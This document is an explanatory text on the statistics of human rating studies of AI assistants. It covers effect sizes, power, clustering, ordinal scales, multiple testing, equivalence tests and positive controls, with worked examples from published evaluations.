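Cohen's d makes different scales comparable by dividing by the standard deviation, but this means it also depends on how much the raters differ. The same 0.3-point gap between the versions gives a d of 0.3 among customers whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1, but 0.5 among students whose ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6.

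When each rater scores both versions, many researchers report d_z instead. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* defines it as the average of the raters' individual differences (B minus A) divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the ratings of both versions have the same standard deviation, and r is the correlation between a rater's two scores, then:

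standard deviation of the differences = standard deviation of the ratings × √(2(1 − r))

d_z = d / √(2(1 − r))

With r = 0.8, the square root is 0.63, and a d of 0.3 becomes a d_z of 0.47.

A fourth measure is the probability that a randomly chosen rating of B exceeds a randomly chosen rating of A. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.3 gives a probability of 58%, where 50% would mean no difference. The paired version is the share of raters who score B higher than A. The table shows what happens to a gap of 0.3 points when the standard deviation is 1.

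| Measure | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| d_z | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Random rating of B exceeds random rating of A | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Same rater scores B higher | 59% | 62% | 68% |

A d of 0.3 from separate groups and a d_z of 0.47 from a within-subject study can describe the same gap, but a reader could easily conclude that the second effect is larger. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* notes that d_z equals the paired test statistic t divided by the square root of the number of pairs, so readers can often calculate it from a published result. To get d, they also need the correlation r or the standard deviations, which many papers leave out. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*, a study of the colours people associate with words, avoids the problem by reporting both d_z and a version that uses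 the ordinary standard deviations.

For a single rating question, the raw difference with its confidence interval is usually the best main result. Cohen's d is useful for combining studies that used different scales, and d_z is mainly for working out how many raters a within-subject study needs.

### How unreliable ratings shrink an effect

The standard deviation in Cohen's d includes measurement error. When separate groups rate one version each, reliability is the share of the variance within a group that comes from people's real opinions of that version. By the true-score model:

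standard deviation of the ratings = standard deviation of the true opinions / √reliability

observed d = true d × √reliability

Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". If the true d is 0.5 and the reliability is 0.5, the observed d will be about 0.35. Random error doesn't change the raw difference on average, so two laboratories could find the same gap in scale points but report different values of d because one used a noisier questionnaire.

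A smaller observed d requires more raters. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two separate groups and a significance threshold of 0.05:

raters per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

A difference has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push half of all studies below the threshold. If it were 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% of studies would find a significant result. With d = 0.5, the formula gives 63 raters per group, and a more exact calculation gives 64. Halving the reliability from 1 to 0.5 lowers d to 0.35 and raises the exact figure to 127, so a study needs roughly twice as many people.

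Researchers can also average several ratings from each person. With four ratings and independent errors, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.8, and the study needs about 80 raters per group instead of 127.

Dividing an observed d by the square root of the reliability gives the true d, provided the reliability figure covers the right kind of error. McKee and colleagues have two reliability figures for warmth, 0.93 from similar adjectives and 0.68 from repeated games. An observed d of 0.35 would become 0.36 using the first figure or 0.42 using the second. Researchers who make this correction should also report the uncorrected d.

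### Small studies exaggerate what they find

The first example used forty raters to compare versions A and B. If twenty rate each version and the true d is 0.3, the study has about a 15% chance of finding a significant difference (its power). If all forty rate both versions instead, and their two scores correlate at 0.8, the power rises to about 83%, as long as neither version affects the rating of the other.

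Low power also distorts significant results. With twenty raters per group and a standard deviation of 1, the observed gap must be about 0.64 points or more to be significant. Since the true gap is 0.3, every significant result in the right direction will be more than double the true gap. If researchers publish only significant results, the published effects will look large, and readers will see no sign that they are exaggerated.

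*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same problem with an example in which 65% of people prefer one chatbot to another. A study of 100 people has more than an 80% chance of detecting this preference. A study of 25 has about a 30% chance, and when it does detect the preference, it will overstate it more than the larger study would.

The effect size in a power calculation should be the smallest that would change a decision, such as the smallest shift that would lead a company to hide its quality scores. An equivalence test requires the same judgement. An effect size taken from a small pilot may be a fluke. Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of plausible effects, and they warn against using a study's own result to calculate its power.

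### A thousand ratings from twenty people

All these formulas assume that ratings are independent, but most raters judge many answers. A strict rater lowers all of her scores, so her fiftieth rating tells researchers less than a first rating from someone new. The intra-rater correlation measures how similar one person's ratings of different answers are. If each rater gives m ratings and the correlation is ρ, then:

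number of independent ratings with the same information = total ratings / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose 20 raters give 50 ratings each and ρ is 0.2. The divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 1,000 ratings carry as much information about the average as 93 independent ones. More ratings from the same people would add little, because the equivalent number of independent ratings can't exceed 20 / 0.2 = 100. If 100 raters gave 10 ratings each instead, the 1,000 ratings would be equivalent to 357 independent ones.

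Researchers who ignore this clustering will often find effects that don't exist. Suppose two such groups rate equally good answers, one group seeing scores and the other not, and the scores have no influence. Researchers who treat the 2,000 ratings as independent will find a significant difference in about 55% of such experiments, instead of 5%.

If every rater scores both versions, severity cancels, but some people may like version B more than others do, and B may do better on some questions than on others. A mixed model takes account of both. For a study in which two assistants answer the same questions, it has this form:

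rating of A = average + rater's severity + effect of the question + error

rating of B = average + rater's severity + effect of the question + **average advantage of B** + rater's extra liking for B + B's extra advantage on this question + error

The average advantage of B is a fixed effect, the quantity that researchers want to know. The terms for raters and questions are random effects, which means that the model treats them as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each term varies. Researchers can add further fixed effects for whether a score is visible or which version comes first, to estimate by how many points each changes the ratings.

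The random effects also show whether a study needs more raters or more questions. If every rater scores both versions on every question:

(standard error of B's advantage)² = variance of raters' liking for B / raters + variance of B's advantage between questions / questions + 2 × error variance / (raters × questions)

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for raters' liking for B, 0.5 for B's advantage from question to question, and 1 for the error.

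| Raters | Questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 50 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 170 | 0.30 |

Doubling the number of raters reduces the standard error more than doubling the number of questions. With only three raters, the standard error cannot fall below 0.29 however many questions the study includes, because three people provide so little evidence about how others would respond.

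When a design is too complicated for a simple formula, researchers can estimate power by simulation. They choose an effect size and the amount of variation between raters and questions, generate thousands of artificial datasets, and run the planned test on each. The power is the share of datasets in which the test finds a significant effect in the right direction.

Card and colleagues estimated how large a difference must be for studies in which people rate computer-written text to detect it reliably. They simulated the most common design they had found in papers from a 2019 conference, with three raters and 100 texts, using the variation between raters and between texts in several large existing datasets. Under conditions typical of most of these datasets, the design had less than an 80% chance of detecting a true difference unless that difference was at least a fifth of the scale's range,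 or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even when ratings varied little, detecting a difference of 0.2 points on such a scale required at least ten ratings of each of the 100 texts.

### Are the steps on a scale equal?

Calculating an average or standard deviation assumes that ratings are interval data, in which equal steps represent equal differences. Ratings from 1 to 5 may be only ordinal, which means that a 4 is better than a 3 but the step between them may be larger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) argues that averaging such ratings can give the higher score to the system people like less. It cites a 2019 survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated ratings as interval data and only one justified this. Adjusting each score for its rater's mean and spread, as the study of AI drawings did, doesn't correct for unequal steps.

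Statisticians have argued for decades about whether ordinal ratings can be treated as interval data. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, found that every article they surveyed in three psychology journals had treated them that way. They showed that this can produce false alarms, hide real effects, and put two averages in the wrong order.

An example shows how the order can change. Suppose raters' impressions of version A average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their impressions of version B average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 2, because some people love it and others dislike it. They rate each version by giving the whole number from 1 to 5 nearest to their impression.

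| Rating | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 4% |
| 2 | 0% | 7% |
| 3 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 48% | 17% |
| 5 | 50% | 60% |
| Average rating | 4.48 | 4.22 |

Version B makes the better impression on average but gets the lower average rating, because the raters who like it most can't go above the top rating. Liddell and Kruschke recommend an ordered-probit model, which assumes that each rater has an impression on a continuous scale and that thresholds divide this scale into the five ratings. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the intervals between them needn't be equal. If it also allows impressions of the two versions to have different spreads, it can detect that B makes the better impression on average.

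However, that lead depends on the assumption that opinions follow a bell curve. The model uses the curve to estimate how far above the top of the scale the enthusiasts' opinions were, which no rater reported. A company might also care more about the 11% of people who gave B a 1 or 2 than about how much B's fans liked it.

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) argue in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* that researchers should first ask whether one version does better across the whole scale. Neither does in the example, since B gets more 5s than A but also more 1s, 2s and 3s. They say that neither a comparison of averages nor a test based on ranks is meaningful in such a case. Their method compares four possibilities: the two sets of ratings have the same distribution, one is shifted by a constant amount, one is higher throughout by varying amounts, or they cross.

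Other researchers defend ordinary averages. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016), a study of texts written by crowd workers, justifies its use of averages by quoting Norman (2010), who wrote that researchers may use such methods on these scales "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". Liddell and Kruschke's later examples of reversed averages show that this claim is too sweeping, though they don't establish how often reversals occur in practice. When the two versions' ratings have similar spreads and don't pile up at one end of the scale, both methods will usually favour the same version.

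The choice of statistical model may also affect power. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) estimated the variation in six sets of ratings of computer-written text, then simulated experiments with 50, 100 or 500 texts and three or ten ratings of each. A mixed model that treated the ratings as ordinal detected real differences more often than one that treated them as interval data. With 50 texts, the ordinal model was about as powerful as the interval model with 100. The gain was largest when the true difference was small and the ratings varied a lot.

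Howcroft and Rieser generated the artificial ratings behind this result with an ordered-probit model, so the ordinal analysis matched the data exactly, which it won't do with real raters. Every true difference they describe simulating was larger than zero, so the results don't show whether the ordinal model also produces more false positives. The advantage is plausible, but these simulations don't justify halving a sample.

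A sensible routine is to publish the percentage of raters who gave each score, report the difference between the averages, and check that difference with an ordinal model. If the two analyses give different results about which version is better, the reason will usually be visible in the percentages.

### Many questions and one significant answer

Researchers often ask about several qualities at once. If two assistants don't differ on any of them and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^k for k tests. Han and colleagues' participants rated their AI managers on six qualities, which gives a 26% chance. The questionnaire for artificial social agents has 19 constructs, which gives 62%. The real figures will usually be lower because the ratings are correlated, as a person who finds an assistant warm tends to find it trustworthy too.

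The simplest correction for running several tests is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. With six tests, each result needs a p-value below 0.0083, and detecting a d of 0.5 takes almost 100 raters per group instead of 64. Researchers can avoid needing the extra raters by naming one main question in advance and treating the others as exploratory.

Less visible choices cause the same problem. A team studying condition order can analyse all the ratings or only those from first encounters, exclude careless raters by a strict rule or a loose one, and stop recruiting after 100 people or continue to 150. If it tries several combinations and reports the best, its p-value no longer means what readers think it does. The ASA statement therefore says researchers should disclose how many hypotheses they explored, how they decided what data to collect, every analysis they ran and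 every p-value they calculated.

Preregistration makes these choices easier to check, though it doesn't improve a poor experiment. Before collecting any ratings, researchers publish a dated plan that names the main outcome, the number of raters, the rules for excluding people and the statistical model. They can still run other analyses, but readers can tell which ones they chose after seeing the data. Dhar and colleagues list preregistration and small trial runs among the proposed remedies for flawed human evaluations.

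### What researchers report

Readers can check few of these things in most published studies. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (June 2026) started from 9,172 papers presented at computational linguistics conferences from 2023 to 2025. Three language models helped select 1,891 that evaluated long passages of computer-written text and used human raters. Five people then hand-coded 284 papers from conferences in 2024 and 2025, and GPT-4o-mini coded the rest.

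Of the papers coded by hand, 46% reported how well their raters agreed, and just under 10% gave a standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval for the ratings. None used a power analysis to decide how many ratings to collect. A typical paper reported 7 of the 20 details checked.

The hand-coded figures also contain errors. In a test on five papers, the coders agreed with the study's leaders on 81% of the yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51, so the 46% figure is approximate. The coders gave credit for any mention of a detail, however inadequate, which probably makes the papers look better than they are. Coding error is less likely to explain the absence of power analyses, because the coders would have had to miss every one.

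GPT-4o-mini's results add little certainty. The model matched the human coders on 94% of 125 test papers on the question about standard deviations and confidence intervals, but always answering "no" would have matched them on roughly 90%, because so few papers report these figures. The study uses the model's answers only to look for trends over time, and it finds no clear improvement.

Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons in 41 papers from the 2019 conference, all with ratings on a scale. Their figures give a rough idea of what has changed.

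| | 2019 papers | 2024–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Most common number of raters | 3 | 3 |
| Number of items rated | 100 or fewer in 69% of experiments | Median of 170 |
| Number of raters not reported | 28% | 23% |
| Number of items not reported | 7% | 15% |

The two reviews covered different kinds of evaluation, so small differences between them mean little. But researchers still most often use three raters, five years after Card and colleagues showed how little such a design can detect. The larger number of items doesn't make up for having so few raters. If raters' preferences differ as much as in the earlier example, the standard error with three raters and 170 questions is 0.30 points, about as large as the 0.3-point difference between versions A and B.

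## When a study finds no difference

Suppose a company makes version B of its assistant cheaper to run than version A and wants to know whether customers find it less helpful. Forty people rate version A, another forty rate version B, and the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.50), which is called a null result. This doesn't show that the two versions are equally helpful, because an experiment with almost no chance of detecting a difference could easily have produced the same p-value.

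### Six explanations for a null result

| Explanation | What researchers would observe |
|---|---|
| The versions don't differ enough to matter | The confidence interval contains only small differences, and the same raters notice a version that is known to be worse |
| Too few raters | The interval also contains differences large enough to matter |
| Noisy ratings | Raters disagree about the same answers, or change their own scores when they see an answer again |
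| A scale at its ceiling | Many raters give both versions the top score |
| A difference nobody noticed | Raters can't say afterwards which version they saw or what was special about it |
| Opposite effects that cancel | The difference runs one way for some raters or tasks and the other way for the rest |

Several of these can be true at once. In Gurney and colleagues' first experiment, only 78 people answered all the questions about the robot's ability, too few to rule out a large effect. The flat raw trend at micro1 reflected both an improving agent and a reviewer who was becoming stricter.

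Opposite effects that cancel out are hard to see when separate groups rate each version. Suppose half the customers find version B's shorter answers 0.4 points more helpful than version A's and the other half find them 0.4 points less helpful. The two versions get the same average rating, and the standard deviation of B's ratings rises only from 1 to about 1.08, which is easy to miss. If each person rates both versions on several questions, researchers can see that some people consistently prefer A and others B. They should name the groups they expect to differ before they look at the ratings, because splitting the raters in enough ways will produce such groups by chance.

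### Neither a difference nor its absence

In the company's experiment, version A scored 0.15 points higher and the standard deviation was 1, so d is 0.15. With 40 people in each group, the standard error is 0.22 and the 95% interval runs from −0.29 to 0.59. The company had decided that a difference of 0.3 would matter. Both zero and 0.3 lie well inside the interval, so the experiment shows neither that the versions differ nor that any difference is too small to matter.

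An equivalence test asks whether the true difference lies inside a margin that researchers have judged too small to matter, here −0.3 to 0.3. The usual method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST:

1. Assume that A is better by 0.3. The observed 0.15 is 0.67 standard errors below that, and chance would produce a result at least this low 25% of the time (p = 0.25).
2. Assume that B is better by 0.3. The observed result is 2.01 standard errors away from that, and chance would produce it about 2% of the time (p = 0.02).

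Researchers can claim equivalence only if both p-values are below 0.05. Here the data rule out B being much better than A, but not B being much worse, so the test fails. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin is quicker and gives the same answer. The interval runs from −0.22 to 0.52, so it doesn't fit. It is a 90% interval rather than a 95% one because each test allows a 5% error at its own end.

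No set of ratings could have passed this test, because the interval is 0.74 wide and the margin is only 0.6. The company would have needed at least 61 people per group to pass, even if the two averages had been identical. It would need about 190 per group to have an 80% chance of passing when the versions really are equal. If the company would be happy for B to be better, it needs only the first of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test.

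A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall inside the margin. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that helps programmers supervise several AI coding agents at once. Sixteen developers worked on one small project with the tool and on another without it. To check that the two projects, Kart and Sparkmatch, were comparable, they averaged the answers to related survey questions and tested for equivalence with a margin of one point on a seven-point scale. The table shows three of the five comparisons.

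| Ratings of | Kart minus Sparkmatch | 95% interval | Different from zero? | Within one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and delegation | 0.01 | −0.82 to 0.84 | Not shown | Yes |
| Control and verification | −0.55 | −0.98 to −0.12 | Yes | Yes |
| Supervision load | 0.21 | −0.94 to 1.35 | Not shown | Not shown |

Developers felt less in control on Kart, but by less than a point, so the paper lists the projects as equivalent on this measure. That is correct under the test's rules, but a one-point margin is generous. With a half-point margin, none of the five comparisons would have passed. This matters little in this study, because developers worked on each project equally often with and without the tool.

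### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data:

Bayes factor for no difference = probability of the data if there is no difference / probability of the data if there is a difference

In their first experiment with sham AI, Kosch and colleagues found a Bayes factor of six to one in favour of no difference. A Bayes factor near 1 means the data hardly favour either hypothesis. A large p-value can't show this. In the company's experiment, the observed difference of 0.15 is halfway between zero and 0.3, so the data fit "no difference" and "a difference of 0.3" equally well, and the Bayes factor is 1.

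Researchers rarely have one exact size in mind, so they describe a range of differences they would expect if there were an effect. If they use a bell curve centred on zero, the company's data favour no difference by 1.4 to one when the standard deviation is 0.3, and by 3.7 to one when it is 1, because the wider curve gives more weight to large differences, which the company didn't find. A Bayes factor therefore depends on the range, much as an equivalence test depends on the margin, and researchers should choose both before they see the ratings.

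### Could the study have detected anything?

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new drug with an established one. If patients improve equally on both, both drugs may work, or neither may have had any effect in the trial because the patients would have recovered anyway or forgot to take their pills. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for testing medicines, discusses this problem in its guideline E10, *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000). It defines "assay sensitivity" as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

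A trial can lack assay sensitivity even when it is well designed. The guideline lists depression among the conditions for which trials often fail to distinguish effective drugs from placebo. One solution is to add a placebo group. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect a working drug, so similar results for the two drugs are evidence that both work.

Careless raters can make two assistants look equally good, and an equivalence test does not solve this problem. If everyone clicked at random on a 1-to-5 scale, both assistants would average about 3, and with enough raters the confidence interval for the difference would fit inside any equivalence margin.

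The equivalent of the placebo group is a positive control, a comparison with a known difference that shows whether the instrument can detect one. The company could deliberately degrade version A by adding a false statement to some of its answers, and have a third group rate the result. With 200 people in each group, two possible outcomes are:

| Comparison | First outcome (95% interval) | Second outcome (95% interval) |
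|---|---|---|
| A minus degraded A | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.55) | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.25) |
| A minus B | 0.04 (−0.16 to 0.24) | 0.04 (−0.16 to 0.24) |

Versions A and B pass the equivalence test in both cases. In the first case, the raters noticed the errors the company had planted, so the company has good reason to think that B is about as helpful as A. In the second, it has no evidence that the raters noticed even the planted errors, so it can conclude very little.

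The degraded version should be worse by roughly the smallest amount that matters. If it answers in gibberish and raters mark it down by two points, this doesn't show that they would notice a smaller flaw. The flaw should also be of the kind the company is worried about. The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study would probably have marked down a rude assistant, but they reported fewer errors in confident answers, even though those answers contained more. Positive controls can also fail by chance. If the true difference is 0.3, a study with 200 raters per group will miss it about 15% of the time.

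### Did a false description change the quality of the work?

Morabito and colleagues also report a null result. Their workers read accurate or misleading descriptions of language models before using them to produce pictures, messages and funny phrases, which GPT-5 then scored. According to the abstract, the quality of the work "depended only on the model's true capability", not on what people had been told.

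In a regression that adjusts for the model's tier and family, quality rose by 0.136 standard deviations with each step from undersold to accurately described to oversold (p = 0.271). Oversold workers are two steps above undersold ones, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. By the same calculation, the top-tier models beat the bottom-tier ones by 0.87 standard deviations. The data are therefore compatible with the description having no effect, but also with overselling improving quality by more than half the gap between the best and worst models. The paper reports no equivalence test, and with an interval this wide, the result would have passed one only if the margin were very generous.

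Some of this imprecision arose because the researchers defined the groups in a way that gave oversold workers mostly weaker models and undersold workers mostly stronger ones. Separating the effect of the description from the effect of the model reduced precision as much as losing 72 of the 162 workers would have. Comparing workers by the page they saw would have avoided this loss, because each page appeared equally often with each model. The standard error for the difference between the top-tier and bottom-tier pages would have been about 0.19 instead of 0.25.

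The workers had noticed the descriptions. They had to pass a three-question check, and oversold workers submitted phrases about twice as similar to the model's wording as undersold workers did. The study could therefore have found no difference in quality because two opposite effects offset each other. Oversold workers asked for more attempts, which might have improved their phrases, but they added less of their own.

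Noise in the quality scores is a more serious concern. Three people scored 54 submissions for each task, and the researchers compared GPT-5's scores with their average. The last column of the table gives the correlation that a perfect judge would have with that average, estimated with the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Task | One person with another | GPT-5 with the average person | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
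| Recreating a picture | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Message to an employer | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Funny phrases | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.68 |

Averaging three people's ratings removes some of their individual error, so a good judge should agree with the average more closely than one person agrees with another. Morabito and colleagues argue that a judge can't reasonably be expected to agree with people more than they agree with one another, but GPT-5 agreed with the average more closely than that on the picture task. On the other two tasks, its agreement was far below what was possible. With only 54 submissions, each of those two correlations could be zero or as high as about 0.4.

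The experiment has a partial positive control, because GPT-5 gave higher scores to work done with stronger models. The difference was significant for the messages (p = 0.016) and the phrases (p = 0.001), but not for the pictures, which all came from the same image generator whichever model the worker used. GPT-5's scores therefore reflected a real difference in the work on the two tasks where they agreed least with people's scores.

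This control has two weaknesses. The gap between the top and bottom tiers was large, so finding it doesn't show that the scores could detect an effect as small as 0.27. Also, GPT-5 was one of the two top-tier models, so it may have favoured work in its own style. It scored work from the GPT family 0.33 points higher than people did and work from the Claude family 0.15 points higher, although the difference between the two families wasn't quite significant (p = 0.07). A better control would be to damage some submissions, for example by taking the joke out of a phrase, and check that both people and GPT-5 gave them lower scores.

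The result is reasonable evidence that the descriptions didn't have a very large effect on quality as GPT-5 judges it. It is much weaker evidence about whether people would have found one group's messages more persuasive or its phrases funnier.

### Two checks for order effects

Researchers often report a null result in passing, when they check whether the order of conditions mattered. Long and colleagues compared their 16 developers' ratings after the first and second sessions on the same five averages. No difference was significant, and the largest d_z was 0.29.

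With 16 people, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 0.75 times the standard deviation of the differences (d_z = 0.75). Given how much the ratings varied, that is between 0.7 and 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, depending on the average. The test was also less sensitive because half the developers had the tool in the first session and half in the second. Any benefit from the tool therefore raised some people's second ratings and lowered others', which added noise. The comparison also can't detect contrast, because contrast needn't change the average rating between sessions.

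The researchers describe this result carefully. They detected no differences, they write, but "the small sample does not rule out learning or carryover effects".

They are less careful with another null result from the same 16 people. The tool didn't significantly improve developers' sense of control or their perceived success in redirecting the agents. They conclude from this that making agents easier to coordinate and monitor "does not, by itself, make agent work easier to verify". Developers did rate their efficiency 1.69 points higher with the tool, so the study could detect a large change in how people felt, but it could easily have missed a half-point improvement in their sense of control.

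*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had a larger sample of 243 people, who traded coloured chips for money in 81 groups of three. Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. An Advisor suggested moves, a Coach commented on moves players had planned, and a Delegate made moves for them. Between 13 and 15 groups played in each of the six possible orders. Zhu and colleagues report in a footnote that tests for learning or fatigue "show no game-order effects".

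Players' profits depended on one another, so the sample for this question is 81 groups, not 243 people. A paired comparison of 81 groups has an 80% chance of detecting a d_z of about 0.31, which makes it far more sensitive than the check with 16 developers. The paper measures a group's profit as a share of the highest possible profit, and its published standard errors imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.25 between groups. The smallest difference the test could reliably detect would then be about 0.08 to 0.11, depending on how similar a group's results were from game to game. The test could therefore have missed an order effect as large as the study's main finding, which is that access to the Delegate raised profit by 0.084.

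The study with 81 groups reported "no game-order effects" when it had only failed to detect any. Only the wording is a problem, because the balanced orders protect the main comparison from practice effects. The study with 16 developers had weaker evidence and claimed less.

Zhu and colleagues also rely on a null result in their main argument. Compared with earlier groups that had no AI, access to the Delegate raised profit by 0.084 (p = 0.033, or 0.10 after correction for three tests), and access to the Advisor raised it by only 0.006. They conclude that the Delegate helps groups and the Advisor doesn't, because people override or ignore the Advisor's good suggestions. That doesn't follow from one significant result and one non-significant one. The 95% interval for the Advisor runs from −0.07 to 0.08, so its benefit could be about as large as the estimate for the Delegate. The same groups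 played with both, so comparing their profits in the two games directly would be a better test. The explanation that people waste the Advisor's good suggestions does have some independent support, since offers that players made with its help produced more joint profit than those they made alone.

### Equivalent to people who disagree

An equivalence test can pass without supporting the claim readers take from it. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (Jung and Na, 2026) tested 32 AI judges, each with a different personality and level of expertise. The judges chatted with an assistant about 15 tasks and scored its quality from 0 to 1. Forty-three people also chatted with the assistant, in 86 conversations, and used the same scale.

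For each task, Jung and Na calculated the average gap between an AI judge's score and a person's score, and the average gap between two people's scores. Across tasks, the gap between AI and person was 0.188 and the gap between two people was 0.201. The difference wasn't significant, but they rightly point out that this doesn't establish equivalence. They therefore ran two one-sided tests with a margin of 0.05. The 90% interval for the difference, from −0.038 to 0.012, fits inside that margin.

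The test shows that an AI judge disagrees with a person about as much as another person does. It doesn't show that AI judges and people give the same scores, because people disagreed so widely that the test could miss a large bias. If scores follow a bell curve, an average gap of 0.201 between two people implies a standard deviation of about 0.18. If an AI judge's scores had the same spread but were all 0.15 too high, its average gap from people would rise only to about 0.235, which is still within 0.05 of the human figure. A judge that gave every conversation 0.77, the overall human average, would have a gap of about 0.14 and so appear to agree with people better than they agree with each other.

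The paper also reports a test with a much wider margin of 0.201, the full amount by which people differ. Its p-value is less than two in a billion, but AI judges could pass this test even if they disagreed with people twice as much as people disagree with one another.

The scores for individual tasks suggest that real differences cancelled out. Overall, people averaged 0.77 and the AI judges 0.80. But on six of the 15 tasks, the difference had a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one such result. The AI judges were more generous on four of the six and harsher on two. One of those two was help with a simple shopping question, which people gave an average of 0.82 and the AI judges 0.68.

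Jung and Na emphasise that only two of the 15 differences remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. This correction reduces false claims of a difference by making differences harder to detect, so a difference that loses significance isn't evidence of agreement. Only three to ten people rated each task, too few to detect most differences.

Across the 15 tasks, the published averages of people and AI judges correlate at only about 0.22, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.7. So few people rated each task, and they disagreed so much, that the human averages are mostly noise, and even a perfect judge might not have matched them much better. The low correlation therefore doesn't prove that the AI judges were poor. Having more people rate each task would make this a better test, and so would including a deliberately degraded assistant that both people and AI judges ought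 to mark down.

### No room at the top of the scale

A ceiling effect occurs when many ratings are already at the maximum, so that a better system can't score much higher. A study can then miss a real improvement. In *PsychAgent*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two people rate counselling conversations by three AI systems from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including ethics and how the system intervened. PsychAgent, the team's own system, averaged 4.30 from one rater and 4.37 from the other. The next best system averaged 3.94 and 4.02.

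The scale worked well enough for this comparison, since both raters put the three systems in the same order. It would work less well for testing an improved PsychAgent. Suppose raters' impressions of a system average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and raters choose the nearest whole number up to 5. The average rating would be 4.32, about the same as PsychAgent's, and half the ratings would be 5s. If a new version raised the average impression by 0.5, the average rating would rise by only 0.30, and 69% of ratings would be 5s.

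The spread of the ratings shrinks too, so d falls from 0.50 to 0.42, a smaller drop than in the raw difference. Detecting the smaller effect takes about 40% more raters. The real loss could be larger or smaller for each of the four qualities, and an average over all four can't show whether ratings of one of them, such as ethics, have reached the top of the scale.

Ceilings affect other measures as well. Long and colleagues gave developers six programming tasks in each session. With ParallelPilot, 14 of the 16 developers finished all six, compared with 8 without it. The average number completed rose by 36%, from 4.19 to 5.69, but nobody could complete more than six. Tasks completed per minute, which has no such limit, rose by 63%.

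For ratings, researchers can fix this by giving the assistants harder questions or asking people to choose between two answers. A rater who would give both answers a 5 may still prefer one.

### Questions that can support a null result and questions that can't

Within one study, a null result can be informative about a quality that was measured well but worthless for one that was measured badly. In Chi and colleagues' study of replies to upset Reddit users, ratings from a single member of the public had a reliability of just under 0.3 for soothing but only 0.08 for endorsing the user's account.

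Suppose a developer changes the chatbot, and three such people rate each reply. If the true d is 0.5 for both qualities, measurement error will shrink it to about 0.37 for soothing and 0.23 for endorsement. With 110 replies from each version, the developer has about an 80% chance of detecting the change in soothing but only a 39% chance for endorsement. If neither difference is significant, the developer has some evidence that soothing didn't change by as much as 0.5, but should make no claim about endorsement. Reporting that "none of the ratings changed" would treat the two as equally well tested.

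### Blaming the instrument

These faults can also serve as excuses. A team that expected its new assistant to seem more trustworthy can blame a null result on careless raters, too coarse a scale or too small a sample. Some of these objections will be true of almost any experiment. If the team raises them only when it dislikes the result, no result can count against its assistant.

A faulty instrument can hide a real difference, but that objection to a null result needs independent evidence, such as a failed positive control, a low reliability coefficient or many scores at the top of the scale. At micro1, the raw scores did hide an improvement, and Zhang and Esposito measured the second reviewer's strictness separately instead of inferring it from the disappointing trend.

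The best protection is to decide before collecting any ratings what each result will mean. For the cheaper assistant, the company could write down a margin of 0.3 points, the number of raters, and the following rules:

| Did raters mark down the degraded version? | 95% interval for A minus B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Excludes zero | The versions differ, and the interval shows by how much |
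| Yes | Contains zero and lies inside the margin | Any difference is too small to matter |
| Yes | Contains zero and extends beyond the margin | The study is inconclusive and needs more raters |
| No | Contains zero | The study can't settle the question, and the company should improve the instrument |

The rules use the 95% interval throughout, which makes equivalence slightly harder to claim than the 90% interval would. Under them, the company can't blame its raters if they passed the positive control, or claim "no difference" if they failed it.

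The margin needs the same protection, because a team that hopes to show equivalence has a reason to make it wide and a critic has a reason to make it narrow. Someone with no stake in the result could set it, or the company could base it on the decision it has to make, for example by working out how large a loss in helpfulness would outweigh the money saved.

The plan should also limit how often the company may change the instrument and try again. If the versions are equal and the company runs the experiment up to five times, stopping at the first significant difference, it has a 23% chance of finding one. So it should report every attempt, including those it blamed on the instrument.
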